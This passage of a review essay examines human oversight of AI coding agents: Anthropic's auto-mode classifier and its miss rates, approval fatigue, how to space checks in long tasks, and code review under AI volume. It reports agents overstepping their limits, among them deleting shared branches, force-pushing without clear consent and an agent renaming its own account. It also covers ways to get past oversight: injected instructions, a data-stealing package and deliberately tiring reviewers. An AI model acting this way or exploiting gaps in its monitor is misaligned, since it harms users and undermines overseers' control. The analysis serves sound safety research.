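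Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This resembles the vigilance decrement, but Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or whether the command's timing was randomized. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the late group may have contained a larger share of careless testers.

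Even early in a session, testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands. This matters more for the design of oversight than the later decline, because breaks and shorter shifts might prevent the decline but would not raise the initial rate.

It is unclear how far the result applies to ordinary programmers. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and some may have approved a strange command because it could damage only a test environment. They were also paid to complete a study, which gave them a reason to work quickly. But they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

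The comparison also favours the classifier in some ways. The experiment used clearly dangerous commands dropped into unrelated tasks, which are easier to classify than actions that go slightly beyond what the user asked. It did not measure false alarms, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic designed the study, sells the product and published the result to explain a change in its default settings. No outside group appears to have published a replication.

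The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He describes a software package whose instructions have the agent run a program before the tests, supposedly to download model files. The program actually steals data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

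Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and some switch to manual approval for work on live systems, which would make serious harm more common in manual sessions even if the two kinds of review worked equally well. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

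### How auto mode works

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 for people who were tired of prompts and might otherwise switch them off. Claude Code handles each proposed action in a fixed order:

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or always require a prompt. It suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program, because they would let dangerous commands skip the classifier.
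2. It allows actions that only read information, and most edits to files inside the project. Programmers usually keep a project under version control, which stores earlier versions, so they can inspect these edits later and undo them.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower second stage reasons about the same information and makes the decision.
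4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, using systems the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing other people's review. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project), and Claude set out to delete branches on a shared server, though the user might have meant only the copies on one computer. Auto mode's rules block this because the request was vague and the deletion could not be undone.

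Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. As a result, neither a persuasive excuse from the agent nor a hostile instruction hidden in a web page can influence the decision. But the classifier sometimes lacks context. If Claude tries to cancel a job that the user never named, for example, the classifier can't distinguish a job number Claude looked up from one it made up.

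Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| | False alarms in 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses in 52 real cases of overreach | Misses in 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through some of the dangerous actions that the first stage caught. The 17% miss rate means that the system missed about nine of 52 cases, which came from sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

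In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated the request "Clean up the PR" as permission for a force push, which overwrites the code's shared history, where a careful person might have asked first. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully, and says it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

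Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions that would each have produced a prompt, and 20 of them are dangerous. At five seconds a prompt, a person who reviews as the testers did would spend almost 14 hours answering and catch about three of the dangerous actions. At the March error rates, auto mode would catch about 17 and block 40 harmless actions. Most of these false alarms would take none of the user's time, because the agent can often find another way to do what was blocked.

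Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, lists auto mode as the usual starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, with a warning that it does not guarantee safety.

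The mechanism for handing control back to a person has become weaker in one respect. In March, a run with no user present ended once it reached the limit on blocked actions. According to Anthropic, Claude now keeps working, although the blocked action still does not run. This prevents a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also removes a point when someone might have asked why the agent kept attempting forbidden actions.

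*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The customers stopped checking routine actions but still reviewed those that were harder to undo or affected other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto approves each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure, and one at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews anything Claude does on his behalf in other teams' work. Anthropic chose these customers, so their satisfaction proves little, but their habits are a sensible use of limited attention.

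### How many requests a reviewer can handle

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to study how many decisions an automatic guard should escalate when each one tires the reviewer. The guard scores every proposed action for risk and escalates those at or above a threshold. A lower threshold sends more actions to the reviewer, whose reliability depends on the number of reviews so far, called the load. Reliability is perfect until the load exceeds a capacity C. After that it is

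r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (load − C)).

Here r is the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action. Each review beyond C lowers r by 0.02, to a minimum of 0.2. With C = 25, r is 1 at the 25th review, 0.7 at the 40th, 0.5 at the 50th and 0.2 from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions. If the guard escalates all of them, the reviewer handles about 60 at the lowest level of reliability. If it escalates 64%, the reviewer handles only 80 actions, about 15 of them at the lowest level. Leaving out harmless actions also brings dangerous ones to the reviewer sooner. A dangerous action in the middle of the 80 would be the 40th review, with a 70% chance of detection. If the guard escalated everything, the same action might be the 62nd, with a 26% chance.

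But a guard that escalates too little will approve dangerous actions by itself. The safest rate therefore lies somewhere between escalating nothing and escalating everything. These are Turan's results for three levels of capacity:

| Reviewer capacity (C) | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
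| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed that fatigue lowers reliability as load rises, and chose the slope and the floor rather than measuring them. The paper states that its result follows from this assumption and is not a finding about real people. It also reports that three reviewer personas played by a language model agreed only moderately on which actions were risky. The "pragmatic" persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the "cautious" one 45. Real programmers may well disagree too, but the simulation can't show how much.

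The rates of 64% to 72% are also unsuitable as targets for everyday work. Turan deliberately chose difficult cases for the set, and 83 of the 125 actions, about two-thirds, needed approval or blocking. Dangerous actions are much rarer in ordinary use, so a reasonably accurate guard would escalate a far smaller share of actions.

The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous command at first, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% even early in a session. If real users are like the testers, fewer prompts might keep the detection rate from falling to 5%, but most dangerous commands would still get through.

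Turan credits the main ideas to earlier work on learning to defer, in which a system learns when to hand a case to a human expert. FALCON, by Zhang and colleagues (2026), accounts for experts becoming less accurate as they tire. DeCCaF, by Alves and colleagues (2024), keeps each expert's error rate fixed but limits how many cases each can take, and treats some mistakes as more serious than others. Turan's contribution was to apply these ideas to the approval of agents' actions. Because a reviewer's accuracy depends on load, someone could also deliberately tire a reviewer with a large volume of requests.

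### Redesigning approval around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues propose a different response to approval fatigue. They warn that overseers lose skills ("oversight degrades the overseer"), and would design agents and workplaces to protect people's judgment and practical ability.

Some of their proposals slow the user down when the stakes are high. The user might have to record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or state what assumption the approval depends on. For less urgent work, the agent could finish a logical unit and present all the changes together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and assign oversight to someone who does not benefit from a quick approval. They could also plant known errors and treat a missed one as a sign that the reviewer needs rest or more training. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large trial of this last technique.

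Mitchell and colleagues also favour limits on what an agent may do without approval, and automatic checks where no human judgment is needed, so auto mode is close to what they recommend in these respects. They and Anthropic disagree mostly about how to use the time it saves. Anthropic presents longer uninterrupted work as a benefit and reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Mitchell and colleagues would use some of that time to keep people able to judge the agent's work, for example by having them regularly do the same work without AI.

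Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because users rarely study them closely and the explanations may be wrong. Approvals could also distort training. If developers treat each approval as a sign of success, tired users will teach agents to make requests that are easy to approve rather than take actions that deserve approval.

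Anthropic's experiment doesn't settle the disagreement. It compared a classifier with people who answered ordinary prompts and had nothing of their own at stake. Nobody has compared the classifier with people answering prompts built on these proposals, so the result shows that the existing prompt works badly but leaves open whether people would do better with another. But Mitchell and colleagues offer no trial in which their measures helped people catch more of an agent's dangerous commands, and they cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

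Adding a question to each permission prompt also takes time. If each question takes 30 seconds, 100 prompts a day add 50 minutes, and users will probably look for a way to switch the questions off. Two prompts a day would add only one minute. The most promising arrangement is therefore to let a filter handle routine actions and give the user a slower, more informative prompt for the few that remain. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that the prompt could usefully show whether the user could recover from the action.

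### Who checks the classifier

When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code lists it and the user can approve it, so users see the false alarms. If the classifier misses a dangerous action, the action runs, and the user may find out only from the damage. Complaints will therefore be mostly about false alarms, which could lead a developer to make the classifier more lenient.

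A count of blocked actions is not good evidence of safety either. Gusto found at least one block in roughly 10% of its sessions, which Vorwerck presents as a sign that the classifier is useful. But at the March false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 harmless actions has almost a 10% chance of containing a false alarm. Gusto could have seen the same figure without any dangerous actions, so someone has to examine what the classifier blocked.

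Apollo Research, an AI safety company, worked with Anthropic to test what auto mode allows by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic made changes, the miss rate across these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

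Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich built a test from 128 scenarios with ambiguous instructions, such as cleaning up branches or cancelling jobs. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 36.8% of the 253 actions in which Claude changed something were edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. Agents often made such edits when the command they expected to use was missing. The researchers counted these edits as misses, which partly explains the high overall miss rate they found. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because users can usually undo them, but that protects only users who look at the changes before the edited files affect anything elsewhere.

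*Shall We Approve?* (2026) found another weakness, involving commands that the user had requested. A deployment tool also replaced a source file with a comment, and a database update also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed both. The paper's alternative is to run a command first in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and report the effects to the AI model that decides. These reports showed the overwritten file and the shrunken database, which was enough to justify blocking both commands. The typical report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the full record, so a person could read it too.

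Anthropic still writes the default rules, trains both the agent and the classifier, and produces most of the published measurements. Because both are Claude models by default, they may misunderstand the same request in the same way, even though the classifier never receives the agent's explanations. Outside auditors would need roughly 600 real cases, far more than the 52 from March, to measure a miss rate of about 17% to within three percentage points.

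An organisation that relies on auto mode can do some of this checking itself. It can plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands to see whether the classifier blocks them, and have people read a sample of the actions the classifier allowed. The sample should include many shell commands with effects outside the project, because version control can't restore a deleted cloud database or recall a published password.

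## Where to place checks in a long task

A permission prompt covers a single action, but a long task can go wrong even when every action looks harmless. If an agent books a hotel for the wrong week, it may then book flights, taxis and restaurants to match. A user who checks only the finished itinerary has to find the mistake and wait while the agent repeats most of the work. A user who checks every step will catch the wrong date at once, but may spend so long checking that booking the trip without an agent would have been easier.

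Longer tasks leave more room for mistakes. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right. At 99% a step, it has a similar chance of getting 100 in a row right.

### How users find and fix an agent's mistakes

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) began by observing eight people supervise three commercial agents. Each person oversaw five tasks, including planning a trip, filling an online shopping cart with pizza ingredients and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. They checked every step of the first task but only the final result of the other four.

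Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end. One of the agents let users take control at any time, but six said this left them unsure when to look. Another complaint was that checking every step would be no better than doing the task oneself.

Most users dealt with mistakes the same way. They compared the final screen with what they had asked for (confirmation). If something was wrong, they read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake (diagnosis). They told the agent how to fix it (correction), then waited while it repeated everything from that step on (redoing). Of the 40 trials, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. In two trials with minor errors, users preferred to download the file and fix it themselves.

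Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that decides when the agent should stop for a check. For each step, the model needs the probability that the agent gets it right and the times for confirming, diagnosing and redoing. The expected time to finish, for any choice of the next check, is

confirmation time + P(no mistake) × T(next check) + the sum over each step m of P(first mistake at m) × [diagnosis + correction + redoing + T(just before m)].

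T is the shortest expected time to finish from a given point. The calculation starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best place for the next check from each earlier point.

In a simulated 16-step task, the model placed more checks in a stretch where the agent was likely to fail. It checked almost every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, and only the final result when the agent got 99% right. The model assumes that the result is clearly right or wrong, that a mistake spoils everything after it, and that a check always reveals whether there has been a mistake.

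### What intermediate checks saved

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues recruited 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised a simulated agent, so the researchers could control its speed and where it went wrong. The tasks were online shopping (8 steps), image editing (12 steps) and the cooking game Overcooked (16 steps). Each participant did every task twice with different content, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The agent made a mistake in each of these six trials and none in a seventh.

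Intermediate checks cut the mean time for a task from 265 to 229 seconds, or by 13.5%. The saving was 17% for shopping, 7% for image editing and 16% for Overcooked. It also depended on when the agent went wrong. Intermediate checks saved about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% to the time when it came late, because the earlier checks had found nothing. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks and 7 preferred a single check at the end.

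Most of the time saved by intermediate checks was time the agent spent working. On average, the agent's work took up 78% of a trial, while users spent 32 seconds confirming and 22 seconds diagnosing. The checks cut diagnosis time by 17%, or only about 4 seconds, but users spent more time confirming. Users benefited mainly by waiting less, and may have given the task just as much attention as before.

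Less waiting benefits someone who sits and watches the agent. Someone who does other work in the meantime would gain less, because each check interrupts that work and the model omits the time needed to resume it.

The user study compared the model's schedule only with a single check at the end. In a simulation, Zhou and colleagues tried placing checks at random. The best random schedules were only slightly slower than the model's, which suggests that the number of checks matters more than their exact positions when all steps are equally error-prone.

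### A simple rule for spacing checks

If all steps are alike, a short formula gives a reasonable interval between checks. The formula is this reference's own and does not come from Zhou and colleagues. Let c be the time one check takes, p the probability of a mistake on each step, and s the time to redo a step.

A user who checks every k steps spends c/k per step on checking. If the mistake is in the last of the k steps, the agent redoes one step, and if it is in the first, the agent redoes all k. The average is (k + 1)/2 steps, so the total cost is about

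c/k + p × s × (k + 1)/2 per step.

The first part falls as the interval grows, and the second part rises. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/k² + ps/2, is zero, which gives

k = √(2c/(ps)).

Suppose a check takes 30 seconds, the agent makes a mistake on 5% of steps, and redoing a step takes 60 seconds. The formula gives k = √20, or about 4.5.

| Steps between checks | Checking, seconds per step | Redoing, seconds per step | Total |
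|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3 | 33 |
| 2 | 15 | 4.5 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| 10 | 3 | 16.5 | 19.5 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 33 |

A single check at the end of a 20-step task therefore adds as much time as checking every step, and checking every four or five steps adds less than half as much. Allowing for mistakes the agent might make when redoing work adds about 2 seconds a step at the best interval, which is still four or five steps.

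The user doesn't need precise figures, since any interval from three to seven steps keeps the overhead within 10% of the minimum. Because of the square root, an agent that makes a hundredth as many mistakes needs checking a tenth as often. The simulated agent in the user study was set to get between 87.5% and 93% of steps right, so a more reliable agent would justify longer intervals than the participants saw.

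The formula can include diagnosis if s also covers the time to inspect a step. In the 16-step simulation by Zhou and colleagues, a check took 10 seconds, inspecting a step took 3 and redoing it took 10. At their standard success rate of 91%, the formula gives an interval of about four steps. At 99%, both the formula and their model give a single check at the end. At 70%, the formula gives a check every two steps, while their model gives one at almost every step, so the formula is only a rough guide for very unreliable agents.

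### Steps that nobody can redo

The formula fails when a step is irreversible, because spending time redoing the step will not undo its effect. Suppose a user checks every five steps and the agent emails 200 customers at step 7. A mistake in step 6 would go unnoticed until the check at step 10, after the emails had been sent. The user needs a check immediately before step 7, whatever the regular interval. That check should also cover the work since the last one, because an ordinary "send" command may send the wrong price list. Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory checks for high-stakes actions to future work.

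Designers can often postpone the permanent effect so that a later check is still in time.

| Tool | How it postpones the effect | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | The system shows what a command would do without carrying it out | The data change before the real run, or the preview leaves out an effect |
| Draft | The agent writes an email or prepares a payment, and a person sends it | The person sends it without reading it |
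| Version control | Software keeps earlier versions of the files | The change has already affected something outside the project |
| Delayed execution | The system waits before acting, and a person can cancel | Nobody looks during the delay |
| Undo | The system keeps what it needs to reverse the action, such as deleted files in a recycle bin | Someone has already read, copied or used the result |

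These tools lengthen the intervention window, but someone still has to look before it closes. A ten-second delay on outgoing email helps a person who spots a typo just after clicking "send", but it is too short for a user who looks at the agent's work once an hour. That user needs a delay longer than an hour plus the time it takes to check the email and cancel it.

Designers can also use staged execution, in which the agent does everything reversible first and saves the irreversible steps for the end. If it has to email 40 customers, it can write all the drafts and ask for one review instead of interrupting the user 40 times. The user can then compare the drafts and may notice that one has a different price. But a careless approval now releases all 40 emails, so the user should take longer over it than over a single prompt, and a cap on the number of emails would limit the damage. Staging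 doesn't work when the next step depends on the result of an irreversible one, such as a customer's reply to an email.

Even when undo works as intended, agents may repeat the mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. They estimated that restoring the agents' own state to just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agents would have repeated the mistake.

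Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not undo the changes it has made to its environment. Wang and colleagues describe an agent working in a simulated company that needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. Resetting the agent would have left the account with the wrong name. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which restored agents repeated actions they had already completed, including payments.

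The same analysis supports checking early. The mistake that led to failure typically occurred 18% of the way through a run and became visible after a median of another 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the failure, but the agents rarely acted on it. A user who carefully reads the plan and the first few results may therefore prevent more rework than one who spaces checks evenly.

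This evidence is provisional. An AI model labelled the runs, and no people labelled them under the same rules for comparison. For 88 of the runs, people had already marked the decisive mistake for an earlier dataset, and the model's choice was within one step of theirs in 59%. The model also had to choose the earliest mistake that contributed to the failure, which favours early ones. None of the 95 runs changed an outside system, so the sample provides little evidence about irreversible harm.

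### Limits on how often an agent may ask

An agent can also interrupt its user with questions, for example about a size or a price limit. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested an interruption budget, a cap on the number of questions an agent may ask during a task. Once the agent reaches the cap, the system blocks further questions and the agent continues without answers. Logins and mandatory confirmations don't count towards the cap, so a budget can be combined with a required check before an irreversible step.

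The researchers tested eight language models on customer-service and shopping tasks. They measured the burden on the user with an attention cost for each question:

1 + reading effort + avoidability.

Reading effort and avoidability each range from 0 to 1, so a clear and necessary question scores close to 1 and a confusing, avoidable one close to 3. Another model scored the questions. A question is avoidable if, for example, the user has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer.

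| Maximum questions per task | Reduction in attention cost | Loss of task reward, in points out of 100 | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

A limit of one question removed about half of the reward that questions had added, which is a large loss if the missing answer concerns a customer's money. The losses are small relative to the average reward of 49.4 points without a limit, but agents earned much of that reward without asking anything.

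A language model simulated the users and revealed certain details only when the agent asked. Human annotators saw only transcripts. When they judged one of two conversations with the same number of questions to be more tiring, they picked the one with the higher measured demand on attention 75% of the time. This supports the measure, but nobody has shown that real customers would find the limits helpful.

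The results also depended on how forthcoming the simulated users were. In a smaller test, the researchers had GPT-6 Astra review its own questions and limited it to one question per task. Its reward rose by 11.7 points when users disclosed only what it asked for, and fell by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmarks' original instructions.

Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%. When agents with a cap also checked each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers, that demand was 13% lower than with the cap alone, with little loss of reward. Without the record, the check removed useful and useless questions alike.

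A single limit on questions won't suit every agent or task. In one set of telecom tasks with no limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. In the shopping tasks, agents with no limit still learned only 31% of the requirements users had withheld, so the larger problem there was that agents asked too few useful questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents that ask better questions should be allowed to ask more.

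### How people check in practice

The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely watched an agent while it worked. Many instead divided a job into small pieces that they could test separately, which is a practical way to space checks. Some also worked out a detailed plan with the agent first, because they would rather change a design than finished code. A mistake found midway could be hard to fix. One developer said redirecting the agent didn't work, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

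Besides skimming the result and relying on the agent's plan, developers treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct and trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. How carefully they checked also depended on the project. One developer read every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. The study covered 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, and did not measure how many mistakes developers missed by taking these shortcuts.

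*Looks Fine to Me* reports a laboratory study in which 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a mistake that the supplied tests did not catch. Although the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they failed to fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

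In 65 of the 71 cases, participants made checks beyond the required tests, but often these could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they failed to recognise what it meant.

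Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. In the second half of the study, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked no more often, but their checks were more effective. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

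A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This result is tentative because the second group had only six people.

The low success rate matters because the spacing rule assumes that every check finds the mistake. Suppose each 30-second check in the earlier example has only a 40% chance of finding it, even if earlier checks missed it. The best interval falls from four or five steps to two, and the overhead rises from 15 to 28.5 seconds a step. With a 60-second check that always found the mistake, the overhead would be only 20.5 seconds a step at an interval of six. Fewer, more reliable checks can therefore take less time overall than frequent, less reliable ones.

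Whether a shortcut is reasonable depends on how often it fails and what happens when it does. The laboratory study used planted defects that would pass the tests, so it doesn't show how common such defects are in ordinary work. Suppose one passing program in 50 has such a defect, and a five-minute review leads to a fix 39% of the time. Fixing one defect would then take almost 130 reviews on average, or more than ten hours. That would be a poor use of time for a prototype but could be worthwhile for software that handles payments.

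Reading an agent's plan can catch a misunderstanding before the work starts, but the plan is weak evidence of what the agent did afterwards. The most common error in Zhou and colleagues' first study was a mismatch between the listed action and the real one. In one case the agent listed a click on July 4th, but the screen showed July 9th. A user with time for only one check of a booking should look at the dates on the screen.

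Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar field is the hardest shortcut to defend, because the user can't tell whether a plausible result is correct. In the laboratory study, Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. An organisation with few experts should therefore save those experts' time for work that other users can't judge, especially when the next step is irreversible.

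## Code review when AI writes most of the code

Software companies already have a routine for having an expert review work before it takes effect. A programmer who wants to change a shared program opens a pull request, which shows the lines to add and remove. A colleague reads it, comments on anything wrong or unclear, and approves it once the author has responded. The author merges the changes into the main version of the code. If the changes cause trouble later, someone can revert them, which restores the earlier lines.

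Code review is easiest to sustain when writing a change takes much longer than reading it, as it usually did before coding agents.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company did not limit developers' use of AI tools.

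Developers started using AI in different months. The researchers compared the change in each developer's monthly output after starting with the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. This controls for anything that affected everyone at once, such as a holiday or the target itself. But developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

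Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times its earlier level in the researchers' main estimate. The unadjusted average rose from 21 pull requests per developer a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

Reviewers could not keep up. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so each reviewer had more than twice as much code to read.

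The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review within months of the announcement. These percentages don't show how much the totals changed, so the table applies them to the growth in volume, with the starting number of pull requests set at 100.

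| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | about 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | about 145 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | about 100 |

Reviews with a comment grew only about as fast as the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model predicts a similar response to congestion.

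A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may still have read it carefully, and the data do not include how long reviewers spent reading. The figures also come from one company over time, with no comparison group, so the effect of AI cannot be separated from the effects of other changes in those months.

Reviewers did not treat AI-written code more leniently than other code. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Pull requests labeled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, drew 9% more human comments, and took 20% longer to go from the first human review to the final decision. The loss of scrutiny seems to have come from the overall volume of code, and it also affected code that people wrote themselves.

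The company's figures on speed could easily have misled a manager. In 2025, the minimum time taken by the slowest tenth of merged pull requests rose to 66 hours from start to finish, and in early 2026 it fell. Among pull requests that a person reviewed with comments, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure fell because the company sent a smaller share of its work through careful review, which had not become any faster.

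### What merge and revert rates can show

One could argue that fewer human reviews do no harm if the code is just as good, and two common measures seem to support this. The merge rate, the share of pull requests that developers eventually merge, fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones also fell slightly.

The merge rate is weak evidence of code quality, because it depends on the same reviewers who may not be reading the code carefully. If they approved everything without reading it, the rate would be close to 100%.

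Reverts are better evidence because they come later, when the code is in use. But a developer reverts a change only after noticing a fault, tracing it to one pull request and deciding that the change is easier to undo than to repair. Once colleagues have built on a change, repairing it is often easier. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew an estimated 2.6 times, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. Without the company's bug reports, the researchers could not tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones. AI tools also write more consistent pull request titles, which makes their bug fixes easier to count.

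He and colleagues looked for new faults more directly. In the one or two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there. This is mildly reassuring, but the test would miss a fault that a colleague fixed or one that surfaced after a month.

Neither measure is sensitive to rare, serious faults. Suppose weaker review lets through one extra security flaw in every 5,000 pull requests. The company's roughly 59,000 AI-labelled pull requests would contain about 12 extra flaws. Even if developers found them all and reverted those pull requests, the revert rate would rise by only 0.02 percentage points.

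The researchers interpret the flat rates as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out other harms. That seems right, because the same rates would appear if automated reviewers were catching as many faults as people used to, or if undiscovered faults were building up.

### What else a review does

Besides finding faults, code review spreads knowledge of the code, so that someone else can repair a program when its author is away. It also gives experienced developers a regular occasion to teach newer ones. A team that measures only faults would not notice the loss of either benefit.

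Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who compared reviews now with reviews before AI-assisted coding, 62% agreed that reviews felt less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. In the same group, 43% agreed that review had become less useful for understanding the code as a whole, and 38% disagreed. One interviewee was reluctant to let an agent do all the reviewing because reading pull requests was the main way to find out what was happening in the product.

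More than half of the reviewers (56%) also said keeping up had become harder, while 22% said it had become easier. About a third said that, at least half the time, they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. One reviewer, describing pressure from colleagues, said "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

AI has also weakened some of the signals that reviewers use to decide how closely to read a change. Reviewers used to read a trusted colleague's work more quickly than a newcomer's. That is unsafe if they don't know how closely the colleague checked the agent's code, and one interviewee now reviews every pull request as carefully as an intern's. Authors are also less help to reviewers. More developers said that authors had become less able to explain a change (49%) than said they had become more able to (26%).

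Some of the change is for the better. In the survey, 71% of respondents said they now concentrated more on larger questions, such as whether a design makes sense. Interviewees said this was partly because AI tools fix small errors first, and partly because reviewers have no time to look for them. The results are self-reported, and only 9% of those invited took part.

### Review in open-source AI projects

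Open-source projects publish their code and usually their reviews, so outsiders can check whether the same thing is happening elsewhere. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield analysed 2,135 repositories (collections of code with their history) from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the nine months to June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were widely used.

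By the end of the period studied, at least 17% of pull requests contained traces of AI, such as a line that a coding tool adds to its work. The true share of pull requests made with AI is higher, because some tools leave no trace. People reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests without traces, about the same as in 2024. For those with traces, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

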